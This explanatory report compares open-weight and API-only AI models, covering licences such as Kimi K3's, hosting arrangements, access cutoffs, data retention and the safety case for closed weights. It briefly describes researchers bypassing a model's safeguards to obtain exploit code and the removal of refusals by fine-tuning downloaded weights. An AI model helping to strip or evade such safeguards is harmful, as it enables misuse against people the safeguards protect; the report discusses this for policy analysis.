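# Open-weight and API-only AI models: what buyers want, how developers compete and what governments do

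## What open-weight and API-only models are

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download and run on hardware they choose. An API-only model stays on computers that its developer or the developer's cloud partners control, and customers use it over the internet. Both kinds write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks as agents, and a person typing into a chat window usually cannot tell which kind is replying. They differ in who holds the model, which determines how much a buyer can alter it and what happens if the developer changes its terms.

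### Weights, tokens and APIs

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively small program that does arithmetic with them. In training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts that text well, so the finished file holds whatever the model has learned. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Anyone who has the file can use the model without paying to train it.

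Open-weight models range from under 1 billion parameters to nearly 3 trillion (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*). Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 27 July 2026, is near the top of that range with 2.8 trillion. Willison (2026) put the download at 1.56 terabytes, more than most laptops can store. The *Kimi K3* entry on Dell's model site lists a server with Nvidia B300 chips as compatible. K3 is a "mixture of experts", meaning that it uses only some of its weights at each step (104 billion, according to 张, 2026, *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*), but the machine still needs access to the whole file. K3's download takes up about half a byte per parameter. At that rate, a 27-billion-parameter model would take about 15 gigabytes, which a good desktop computer can manage.

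Models read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and sellers charge per million tokens. Moonshot's own launch price for K3 was $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so having it read a 100,000-word novel cost about 40 cents. Customers reach the model through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which their software sends text to a provider's servers and gets the model's answer back. They never receive the model file this way. Companies sell open-weight models through APIs too, so "API-only" refers to models that are not also available to download.

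### What a buyer can do with each

A buyer who has a model's weights can choose where to run it, including on machines with no internet connection, and does not have to send sensitive data to anyone. With an API-only model, the buyer depends on the provider's capacity and willingness to serve. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that K3 was available only from Moonshot for its first days on the market, and that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model because demand had exceeded its computing power. Once the weights were released, other companies could serve the customers Moonshot had turned away.

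Researchers who hold a model's weights can also study its internal calculations and probe it for flaws for as long as they like. Bengio and colleagues point out that providers of closed models, by contrast, control and monitor what outsiders try. But nobody can read a file of weights as a programmer reads source code, and the file does not list the texts used in training.

Changing a model mostly means fine-tuning it, or training it further on chosen examples. Bengio and colleagues mention adapting models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. Access to the weights also lets a malicious user train away the safeguards, which is the main safety objection to releasing them. Some API-only developers also sell fine-tuning, but they do the work on their own servers, within limits they set, and they keep the altered model.

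A developer can update or withdraw an API-only model regardless of what its customers prefer. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), a study that used models to simulate survey respondents, treats this as a reproducibility problem, because hosted commercial versions can drift, while researchers can pin open weights to one version and rerun them indefinitely. But if a developer finds a dangerous flaw in its open-weight model, it cannot recall the copies or make users install the repaired version.

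### The range of access

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a scale, which Bengio and colleagues divide into the seven levels below. The examples are theirs, except for Olmo 3 in the last row, which comes from *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a Harvard guest lecture by a researcher who helped build the Olmo family.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; the developer keeps the model for itself | Flamingo (Google) |
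| Hosted access | Use the model through one particular app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the developer's servers | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download the weights, run them and alter them | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also study how the developer made the model, within licence limits | BLOOM (BigScience) |
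| Fully open | All of this, with no restriction on use | Olmo 3 (Ai2) |

Bengio and colleagues call the first four levels closed. The boundaries between the other levels are less clear. Lambert counts BLOOM, a model that a large research community trained in 2022, as fully open because its makers published the weights, data and code, but Bengio and colleagues place it one level lower because of its licence. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall between open-weight and fully open because the company publishes much, but not all, of the training data. A model's level can also change. Moonshot sold access to both K3 and its successor through an API before it released the weights.

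### Why "open-weight" does not mean "open source"

Journalists and companies often call any downloadable model open source. The term comes from software, where the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, has maintained the standard definition since 1998. Under that definition, anyone may see the source code, change it, pass it on and use it in any field. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent to source code is the training code and a full account of the training data, which a competent team would need to rebuild the model. Weights are the product of training. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that users without the code and data cannot reproduce a model from scratch, however freely they can modify it.

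Hardly any prominent model meets that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the data recipe that the OSI's definition requires. K3 is typical. NVIDIA, which lists the model in its catalogue, notes that Moonshot's documentation does not disclose the specific pretraining datasets or how the company collected and labelled them. Willison observed that Moonshot's own materials say "open weight" and never "open source". Some models do meet the standard, including Olmo 3 and EleutherAI's Pythia. Mozilla also describes a national model that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released with its data and training code.

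How much access to training data matters depends on the buyer. A company can run a capable model on its own servers without seeing the data, but an auditor can learn little from the weights alone about whether the model was trained on copyrighted books or on the test now being used to measure it. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) acknowledges that open weights have immediate value because they free adopters from a particular vendor, but objects that the original developer's choices become everyone's defaults and downstream users cannot check them.

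### Licences

Weights come with a licence, which is a separate issue from the missing data. Five of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's study have an OSI-approved licence, but that alone does not make them open source.

Lambert sorts licences into two groups. Permissive licences let anyone use, modify, sell and redistribute the model if they keep the copyright notice. The common examples are the MIT licence (DeepSeek, GLM-5.2) and Apache 2.0 (gpt-oss, Google's Gemma 4). Custom licences add conditions, usually a revenue threshold, a branding rule or a list of forbidden uses. In its terms for the first three generations of Gemma, Google also reserved a right to restrict use remotely.

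Moonshot AI's custom licence for K3 begins much like the MIT licence, with free permission to use, copy, modify, fine-tune and sell the model, but adds two clauses. The first covers "Model as a Service", defined as giving third parties access to the model's output or to fine-tuning with meaningful control over inputs, parameters or training data. A company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 "for any commercial purpose" if it or any affiliate runs such a business and the group's total revenue exceeds $20 million over any consecutive 12 months. The second clause requires the owner of any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display "Kimi K3" prominently on screen. Neither clause applies to internal use, such as a manufacturer running K3 for its own engineers, or to customers who get K3 from Moonshot or from a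 host that Moonshot has certified.

The revenue test is based on the whole group's revenue, regardless of how much K3 brings in. *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives the example of a start-up that earns $19 million a year entirely from selling model access, which falls outside the clause, and a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue, which falls inside it on the day it starts to offer K3. On a plain reading, the same cloud company would also need Moonshot's agreement to build K3 into an ordinary consumer app.

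Terms differ between models from the same developer, so a company's reputation for openness is a poor guide. Alibaba put a revenue condition on its flagship Qwen3.8-Max but left the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0. MiniMax relaxed its terms, from a ban on commercial use of M2.7 to a $20 million threshold for M3. It is also unclear how well any of these conditions would hold up, and a licence does little to restrain anyone but companies with lawyers and something to lose. Lambert notes that courts have yet to test many of these conditions, and Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work despite an express prohibition.

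### Who runs the model

People often use "open" as if it meant "running on our own machines". Three different arrangements hide behind that assumption.

The first is self-hosting, where the buyer downloads open weights and runs them on hardware it controls, whether owned or rented. The buyer has all the freedoms described above, but also has to do all the work of keeping the system running.

In the second, the buyer rents an open-weight model from a hosting provider, which runs it on its own servers and charges by the token. On the day Moonshot released K3's weights, seven providers were already selling access to it through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that customers can use Amazon's new model, Ergo, through its Bedrock service or download it and run it themselves.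 For the customer, renting is close to using an API-only model, because prompts go to another company and that company sets the terms. Databricks, which rents out Kimi models, forbids its customers to use the models or their output to build competing ones, a restriction that the K3 licence does not contain. Unlike the user of an API-only model, however, the renter can move the same model to another host or download the weights.

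In the third arrangement, a developer installs a closed model in the customer's own data centre or a walled-off part of a cloud, under a private contract. Google has sold its Gemini models this way since 2025. The customer's data stays within that environment, but the customer has no right to publish the model or move it elsewhere, and can use it only while the contract lasts. A bank may therefore describe its AI as "in-house" when the model is closed, or as "open" when every request goes to an outside firm.

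Much open-weight use is rented. Gillin reports that open-weight models' share of token traffic through Vercel, another gateway to many models, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, and that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter that month were open-weight. These figures are evidence of renting because the gateways route tokens to hosted models, but they can't show what share of all open-weight use is rented because they exclude models that buyers run privately. Even researchers who value control often rent. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* praises open weights for being easy to pin, but the study used an open-weight model, LG's K-EXAONE, through a hosted endpoint.

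### From GPT-3 to December 2026

OpenAI set the API-only pattern in 2020 by offering GPT-3 to outside developers as an online service and keeping the weights private. Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, at first only to researchers, and followed it in July with Llama 2, which most businesses could use. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at each step, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). OpenAI returned to open weights in August 2025 with two gpt-oss models, its first since GPT-2 in 2019. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is four times the size of R1 and came close to the best closed models on several benchmarks.

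The strongest models on sale in December 2026 are still API-only. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on 3 December, and OpenAI's GPT-6 models are also API-only. Raschka ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the same as K3, with more training for coding and long agent tasks, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, also publish weights, making China the largest source of strong open-weight models.

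American and European companies have also been releasing open-weight models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, covered the French company's release in late October. Two weeks earlier, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) had announced a model with 816 billion parameters. Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released on 1 December under its own licence, has since become the highest-placed American model in Raschka's ranking. Several developers now release the weights of some models but not others. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported that Meta has not released the weights of a more advanced model, Muse Wonder. Google sells access to Gemini and gives away the smaller Gemma.

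## The buyers' case for models they control

The strongest models are API-only, so a buyer that insists on holding the weights usually has to accept a weaker model. Some buyers think this is worthwhile because a company that builds on a rented model depends on decisions it has no say in. The provider can cut off access, raise prices, change the terms or retire the model. It also receives whatever data the company sends and may launch a competing product. These buyers argue that a company avoids all of these risks by running downloaded weights on its own machines.

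### Who makes the argument

Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, wrote in a July 2026 LinkedIn post that closed providers were forcing customers to let them retain data and gaining "immense leverage" over their businesses (The Next Web, *Mistral CEO warns closed AI models give providers ‘immense leverage’*). He argued that a model becomes more useful as a company connects it to internal documents, records and software, but that each connection also shows the provider more of how the business works. Mensch wants companies to use open models, keep their data in open systems, strictly control what the AI can access, and keep training their models on records of their own work. He admitted that this would mean rebuilding a company's whole IT system. At a summit in India, he said that everyone running AI should have access to the "on and off button" (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle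 East, *Mistral’s Mensch Pitches Open-Source AI as Key to Digital Sovereignty*).

Mensch has a commercial interest in what he recommends, because Mistral sells Forge, a platform for training custom models, and Studio, software for managing AI systems. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was pitching Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. Vipul Ved Prakash also has a commercial interest, because he runs Together AI, which hosts open-weight models and helps customers retrain them. He described "almost a stampede" towards such models in SiliconANGLE's *Open-weight AI models drive shift to data control* (2026).

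Buyers are more cautious. Scott Likens of the consultancy PwC said in August 2026 that open-weight models were among the three topics clients discussed most, but that he did not yet see companies using them at scale. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, Kulp (2026) interviewed Likens and several executives who were trying the models. Fitz Nowlan of SmartBear, which makes software for IT teams, said the attractions were lower cost, faster responses and less risk that an AI lab would build a rival to SmartBear's product. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes fully open models, said interest was strongest in regulated industries such as finance and healthcare, and among companies that had finished experimenting and wanted to cut the cost of heavy use.

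Some start-ups have gone further and turned to models of their own. Abridge is building a clinical model on weights from Nvidia, and Decagon, which automates customer service, sends 80% of queries to its own models, according to *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026).

### Losing access

Mensch's example of a cutoff is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool included access to Anthropic's Claude models. In early June 2025 its chief executive, Varun Mohan, wrote on X that Anthropic had cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the Claude 3.x models with less than five days' notice. Mohan added that Windsurf had wanted to pay for the full capacity (Heath, 2025, *Popular AI apps get caught in the crosshairs of Anthropic and OpenAI*). News outlets had recently reported that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, was buying Windsurf for $3 billion.

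Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan instead emphasized that computing capacity was short and that the company was reserving it for lasting partnerships. Particle.news' *Anthropic Cuts Windsurf’s Claude Access Following OpenAI Acquisition Reports* says that Windsurf's users could still use Claude if they bought their own API key from Anthropic, and that Windsurf offered them Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a reduced rate. OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf fell through that July.

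Cursor, another coding tool, had more warning. SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX it intended to wind down the contract under which Cursor offered OpenAI's models. It proposed a shutoff date of 12 November and said it would not supply future models, including Astra.

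OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company gave the longest notice that the contract provided. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms.

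According to The Free Press Journal, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, that most users would notice little difference, and that the two companies were in talks. Truell had an obvious reason to play down the loss. Developers could still use OpenAI models in Cursor with their own API keys (IDC, 2026), so the withdrawal affected Cursor's ability to resell the models more than developers' access to them.

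A government can also cut off customers' access to a model that the provider wants to keep offering. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, alongside Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the company received a US export-control directive to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. It could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Customers who bought through Amazon's cloud also lost access, because Anthropic asked Amazon to revoke it for "all users in all regions", LBC reported. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

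Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. The letter cited national security but gave no specifics, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models on the market could do the same and that recalling products on such grounds would stop new releases across the industry.

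The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Access began to return on 1 July, less than three weeks after the order. Anthropic had added a filter to the service that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

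Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) found that Fable's daily volume on Vercel's gateway returned almost exactly to its level before the ban, though the customers may have been different. Nine in ten of the teams using Fable in July had never used it before, and Vercel concluded that the customers had changed.

The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. Fable had been on sale for only three days when the order came, so most of its eventual users had had little chance to try it. If 100 teams used it in June and 1,000 in July, nine in ten of July's teams would be new even if all of the first 100 had returned. The volume figure does suggest that the original teams were using Fable less than before, if newcomers accounted for part of July's use and the daily total did not rise. But many teams test a model heavily in its first days, and Vercel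 does not report what share of the original teams came back.

Downloaded weights would have prevented all of these interruptions, because nobody can switch off a copy on the buyer's own machine. A rented open-weight model gives much of the same protection, since a customer whose host drops it can move to another host. A government can still order hosting providers in its territory to stop serving a model, or forbid companies to use one. And if a developer stops publishing weights, its users are left with the last version they downloaded, which newer models will soon overtake. Windsurf could not have protected its access to Claude in either way, because Claude is API-only. It would have had to build on a different model from the start.

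### New terms and retired models

Cutoffs are rare, but prices and terms change often. Constantin reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now charge business customers for usage on top of a subscription, and that this hurt start-ups such as the legal-software company Harvey when use of their agents jumped. Rajeev Singh, who runs the work-management company Smartsheet, told Kulp that most software vendors were probably considering open-weight models as a hedge against volatile token prices, though Smartsheet still mostly used models from Anthropic and Amazon. A buyer that runs its own copy of a model avoids a provider's price changes but has to pay for machines and staff.

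Providers also retire models, usually on a published schedule. GitHub (2026) announced on 13 January 2026 that it would remove Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and other models from its Copilot coding assistant five weeks later, on 17 February. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice, and any model sooner than planned if safety or compliance concerns require it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it in the API, and let business customers use it in their custom assistants until 3 April, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Some API customers can pay for dedicated capacity to keep a model running after its shutdown date.

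When a developer retires an API model, a company that has tuned its prompts to that model must test them on the replacement, which may respond differently. A bank or hospital that has to document how it validated a system has more to redo. A buyer that downloads a model's weights can keep using the same model until it chooses to replace it.

Most buyers, however, seem happy to replace models quickly. On Vercel's gateway, 81% of the tokens in July 2026 went through models that were not available there six months earlier. Being able to keep an old model matters most to buyers who need the same result next year, such as researchers and companies whose regulators ask how a system reached a decision.

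### What leaves the building

When an employee asks an API-only model to summarise a contract, the company's software sends the provider the question, the full text of the contract and the standing instructions that tell the model how to behave. The model retains nothing between requests, so a follow-up question has to include the whole earlier conversation. An agent sends far more, including the files it opens, the database records it looks up and the results of the commands it runs. Encryption protects this data in transit, but the provider's servers have to decrypt it before the model can process it. The provider therefore has a readable copy for at least a few seconds, and the customer relies on its contract with the provider to govern what happens to that copy.

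The strictest common arrangement is zero data retention, in which the provider promises not to store prompts or answers after it has replied. The customer still sends its data to the provider, but if the provider keeps its promise, no copy remains for a thief to steal, an employee to read or a court to demand.

A provider can withdraw the zero-retention option for its newest models, as Anthropic did in June 2026. It required at least 30 days' retention for all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including traffic through other companies' clouds. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the rule overrode customers' existing zero-retention agreements for those models, with no opt-out. Eligible customers could keep zero retention only by staying on Anthropic's earlier models.

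The company said it needed the records to study and stop attempts to get past the safeguards. It promised to log every time a person looked at them, to delete them after 30 days in almost all cases and not to train Claude on them. JetStream Security, a security vendor, warned that reviewers could still see flagged material, which might include privileged legal communications or medical records.

Customers objected, and OpenAI still offered zero retention. By early September Anthropic was backing away from the rule (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). It promised a replacement in the autumn that would store the records in cloud infrastructure the customer controls, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. The episode supports Mensch's complaint about forced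 retention, but it also shows that large customers have leverage when they can switch to another provider.

Courts can also override a provider's deletion policy. During the *New York Times* copyright case, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs. The Next Web notes that the order excluded enterprise customers and API customers with zero retention, and that the court later lifted the blanket requirement. Strong contracts did protect customers in that case.

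Regulated firms often speak of local processing as a legal duty, but the main laws seldom go that far:

- **Health.** The US health-privacy law HIPAA lets a hospital pass patient records to an outside company that signs an agreement to protect them.
- **Personal data in Europe.** The GDPR also allows outside processors under contract, with extra conditions for sending data out of the European Economic Area.
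- **Law.** American lawyers must make reasonable efforts to keep clients' information confidential. In 2024 the American Bar Association advised them to get a client's informed consent before entering such information into AI tools that learn from what users type.
- **Finance.** The EU's DORA regulation makes banks specify in contracts where a supplier will process data, and plan how they would leave any supplier that supports a critical function. India's central bank has required payment companies to store payment data in India since 2018, but a provider with an Indian data centre can comply.

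Some work has stricter rules. Classified government work has to stay on approved networks, and some clients' contracts forbid sharing their files with third parties. Downloaded weights work well in both cases. A closed model can sometimes work too, if the provider installs it in the customer's own data centre. A rented open-weight model may not, because its host receives the prompts. For many hospitals, law firms and banks, self-hosting is more a way to reduce risk and paperwork than a legal requirement.

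Self-hosting also makes the buyer responsible for security. Harman Kaur of Tanium, a cybersecurity company that was evaluating an open-weight model, told Kulp that a company must decide which model to use, how to host it and where to start. Kulp adds that buyers should check where a download comes from, because it could carry malware.

### Suppliers that become competitors

Evidence supports part of Mensch's charge against the labs. Anthropic cut off Windsurf while building its own coding tool, Claude Code. IDC judged that OpenAI strengthened its own coding tool, Codex, by leaving Cursor, a leading alternative way to use OpenAI's models. The Brookings Institution has also warned that model providers increasingly compete with their customers as the providers look for revenue from applications, according to The Next Web.

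Cursor had seen the danger months before OpenAI's announcement. On 5 January 2026 Truell called an "emergency" staff meeting and said the company had to build its own model, according to The Executive Brief's *Michael Truell told Cursor to cancel meetings*. Truell was then worried about Anthropic, a Cursor supplier. After OpenAI's decision, Anthropic promised Cursor more computing power for Claude. This helped, but Cursor still relied on a company whose product competes with its own.

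Mensch went further, alleging that some labs use what they learn from customers' data to compete with their most successful customers (quoted in The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Mensch says proprietary AI models give labs a front-row seat*). He offered no evidence. The labs would hardly need such data to know that coding tools were selling well, since public reports showed it.

Holding a model's weights keeps a company's prompts away from a potential rival and stops that rival from cutting off supply. But the rival can still enter the company's market, perhaps with a better model than any the company can download. Constantin reports that Anthropic showed a slide at an investor forum about start-ups that build their own models, and reminded the audience that Harvey still needed Claude Opus for its hardest tasks.

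### Protection without the weights

A company can reduce these risks by using several suppliers. Customers of Vercel's gateway can switch models by changing one line of code. Among the thousands of teams that ran more than 10 million tokens in both June and July 2026, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models. Vercel sells the gateway, so it has an interest in making switching sound easy. The line of code only redirects the request, and the customer still has to check that the new model does the job as well. But a company that has done this in advance can keep operating if it loses a supplier.

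Having several suppliers helps less when one government can restrict them all. In the same period, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A foreign company that had split its work between Anthropic and OpenAI could have been unable to use either lab's newest model, though it would still have had their older ones. Such a company could also keep a tested open-weight model in reserve, which is far less work than moving everything to one.

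Contracts can secure notice periods, limits on data use and fixed prices, though a small customer may have to accept the provider's standard terms. Cursor's contract gave it about eleven weeks' notice, while Windsurf got less than five days, but it also let OpenAI cancel when Cursor changed hands. No supplier can promise to ignore an export order. After the Fable directive, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to check users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

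European customers have some rights that do not depend on bargaining power. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets customers of cloud services leave a provider on no more than two months' notice. The provider must then help them move their data, normally within 30 days, and under the Act as adopted it may not charge for the switch from 12 January 2027. These rules make it easier to retrieve stored files and records, but they do not entitle a customer to the model's weights or make a replacement model behave the same way. As Constantin points out, they also do not protect customers whose provider cuts them off. A European start-up in Windsurf's position could not have used them to get more than the five days Windsurf had.

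## The case for keeping weights closed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could settle most of these complaints by letting customers download their best models. They refuse partly for commercial reasons and partly for safety. When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, it said that selling access would help pay for its research, that few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and that it could respond to misuse more easily if it offered the model as a service. The affordability argument is much weaker now that hosting providers run much larger models for anyone who pays by the token. Revenue and misuse are still the main reasons for keeping weights closed.

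OpenAI was more open at first. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) recounts that it published the code and weights of GPT-1, then released GPT-2 in stages because it feared uses such as influence campaigns. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, later predicted that within a few years everyone would find it obvious that "open-sourcing AI is just not wise". Other observers noticed that the secrecy began just as the models became worth selling. Safety and profit both favoured closing the weights, so it is impossible to tell from the timing which mattered more.

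### Recovering the cost of training

A developer pays for training before it makes its first sale. If anyone can copy the model, the developer has to compete with companies that paid nothing to train it.

Suppose a developer spends $500 million on training a model and expects customers to use 250 trillion tokens before a newer model replaces it. Running the model costs $2 per million tokens, and recovering the training cost adds another $2, so the developer breaks even at a price of $4. If it publishes the weights, a hosting provider with the same running costs can charge $2.20 and make a profit. A developer that matches this price and keeps every customer earns 20 cents per million tokens above its running costs, or $50 million in total, which leaves it $450 million short. If it keeps charging $4, customers who care about price will leave.

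The figures are invented, and a real developer could reduce its losses by selling the model through its own API for a few months before releasing the weights, or by using a licence that makes large hosts pay, as Moonshot did with K3. Keeping the weights private is simpler and doesn't depend on a court enforcing the licence. But it only stops rivals from selling the same model. A closed developer still has to compete with every other model that can do the job, including ones customers can download.

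Björkegren cites two 2025 papers that found that open-weight models sell for 70–90% less than closed models of equivalent ability. Competition between hosts would produce a gap like this, but the figure does not show how much of the closed developers' higher price pays for training and how much is profit or payment for other services.

Anthropic is counting on a lot of future income. In October 2026 it filed an S-1, the document a US company publishes before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand. Some of that computing power will train models and some will answer customers' requests, but Anthropic needs customers to keep buying tokens to pay for both. Constellation Research's *Anthropic* suggested that the company release a "safe"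 open-weight model, since Google and OpenAI already have them, but warned that this could hurt its revenue.

### What else the customer pays for

An API contract also covers work that a company running its own model would have to do or pay for. The provider keeps the servers running, improves the model, answers support calls and obtains the security certifications that a bank's auditors ask for. In late 2023 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over their models' output.

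For large customers, these extras may matter more than the model. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, says companies have built Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, into the systems they use to test, release and audit software. PitchBook expects a lead on benchmarks to fade within a year or so but the cost of switching to last. It argues that open-weight models can catch up on test scores without offering the same integration and support.

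Vercel's figures on how quickly its customers change models seem to contradict this. But those customers chose a gateway designed for easy switching, and a team that sends text to an API has much less to rebuild than a company whose engineers work inside Claude Code all day. A better objection is that the extras don't depend on closed weights. Amazon can sell support and certified servers for an open-weight model, and so can the model's own developer. The extras explain why many buyers prefer a service, but developers still keep weights closed mainly because they have to pay for training.

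### Safeguards that stay with the service

The developer of a closed model trains it to refuse dangerous requests. The provider adds classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers for signs of misuse, and can also keep logs and ban accounts. Someone who downloads a model's weights gets the trained refusals but none of the other protections, and can remove the refusals with further training.

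A provider can also fix a service for everyone at once, as Anthropic did when it added a filter to Fable 5. If Fable 5's weights had been open, anyone who had already downloaded them could have kept using the model without the filter.

This protection reduces customers' privacy, because a provider can spot misuse only by looking at what people send. That is the reason for the 30-day retention rule that greatly annoyed Anthropic's customers. A provider that promises to store nothing can still scan each request as it arrives, but it will have more trouble noticing someone who spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests.

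Bengio and colleagues expect most users to lack the skill or motive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, but worry about a determined minority. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take down a dangerous model, which stops many casual users, but others may already have saved copies or posted them elsewhere. Attackers may also be able to search an open-weight model for weaknesses that work on similar closed models. If they searched a closed model directly, its provider would be more likely to notice.

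Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which people with harmless aims damaged a model's safety training while fine-tuning it, and warn that standard tests often miss the damage.

The most promising defence for developers who publish weights is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as protections added later, though it may also make the model worse at legitimate work. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, it retrained versions of them for harmful tasks and reported that these versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. This test is more informative for an open-weight model than checking whether the original refuses harmful requests, since attackers will modify it. But researchers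 still struggle to measure how well such defences would work against real attackers.

Most of this evidence concerns what people could do with open weights. Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse, but argued that waiting for it would be a serious mistake.

### What the closed developers ask governments to do

Anthropic does not want governments to ban open weights, contrary to what many people assume about closed labs, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a July 2026 statement of the company's position. The statement followed reports that US officials might bar American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wrote that a ban would shield US AI companies from competition but would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to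 be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei's larger fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, whether or not it publishes them. To address misuse, he wants governments to require safety tests before any sufficiently capable model is released, open or closed. The results would show whether open weights add risk and whether developers can reduce it. He conceded that the tests would have to be worldwide to work, but thought China might cooperate on biological weapons risks out of self-interest.

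Open-weight developers would probably find the same tests harder to pass. A closed developer can cite its classifiers and account checks, while an open-weight developer has to assume that someone will remove its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues recommend extra tests for open-weight models for this reason. The difference may be justified, but it also favours the companies proposing the rule. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, have warned that such scrutiny could become "regulatory capture", in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors.

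The closed developers also disagree with one another. Within days of that article, OpenAI and Google, which keep their own best weights private, joined Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies in signing a letter that urged Washington not to restrict open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described Anthropic as the most prominent holdout.

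### When similar weights are already public

Withholding a model does little good if people can download an equally dangerous one. Researchers therefore ask about marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond that from existing models and other technologies.

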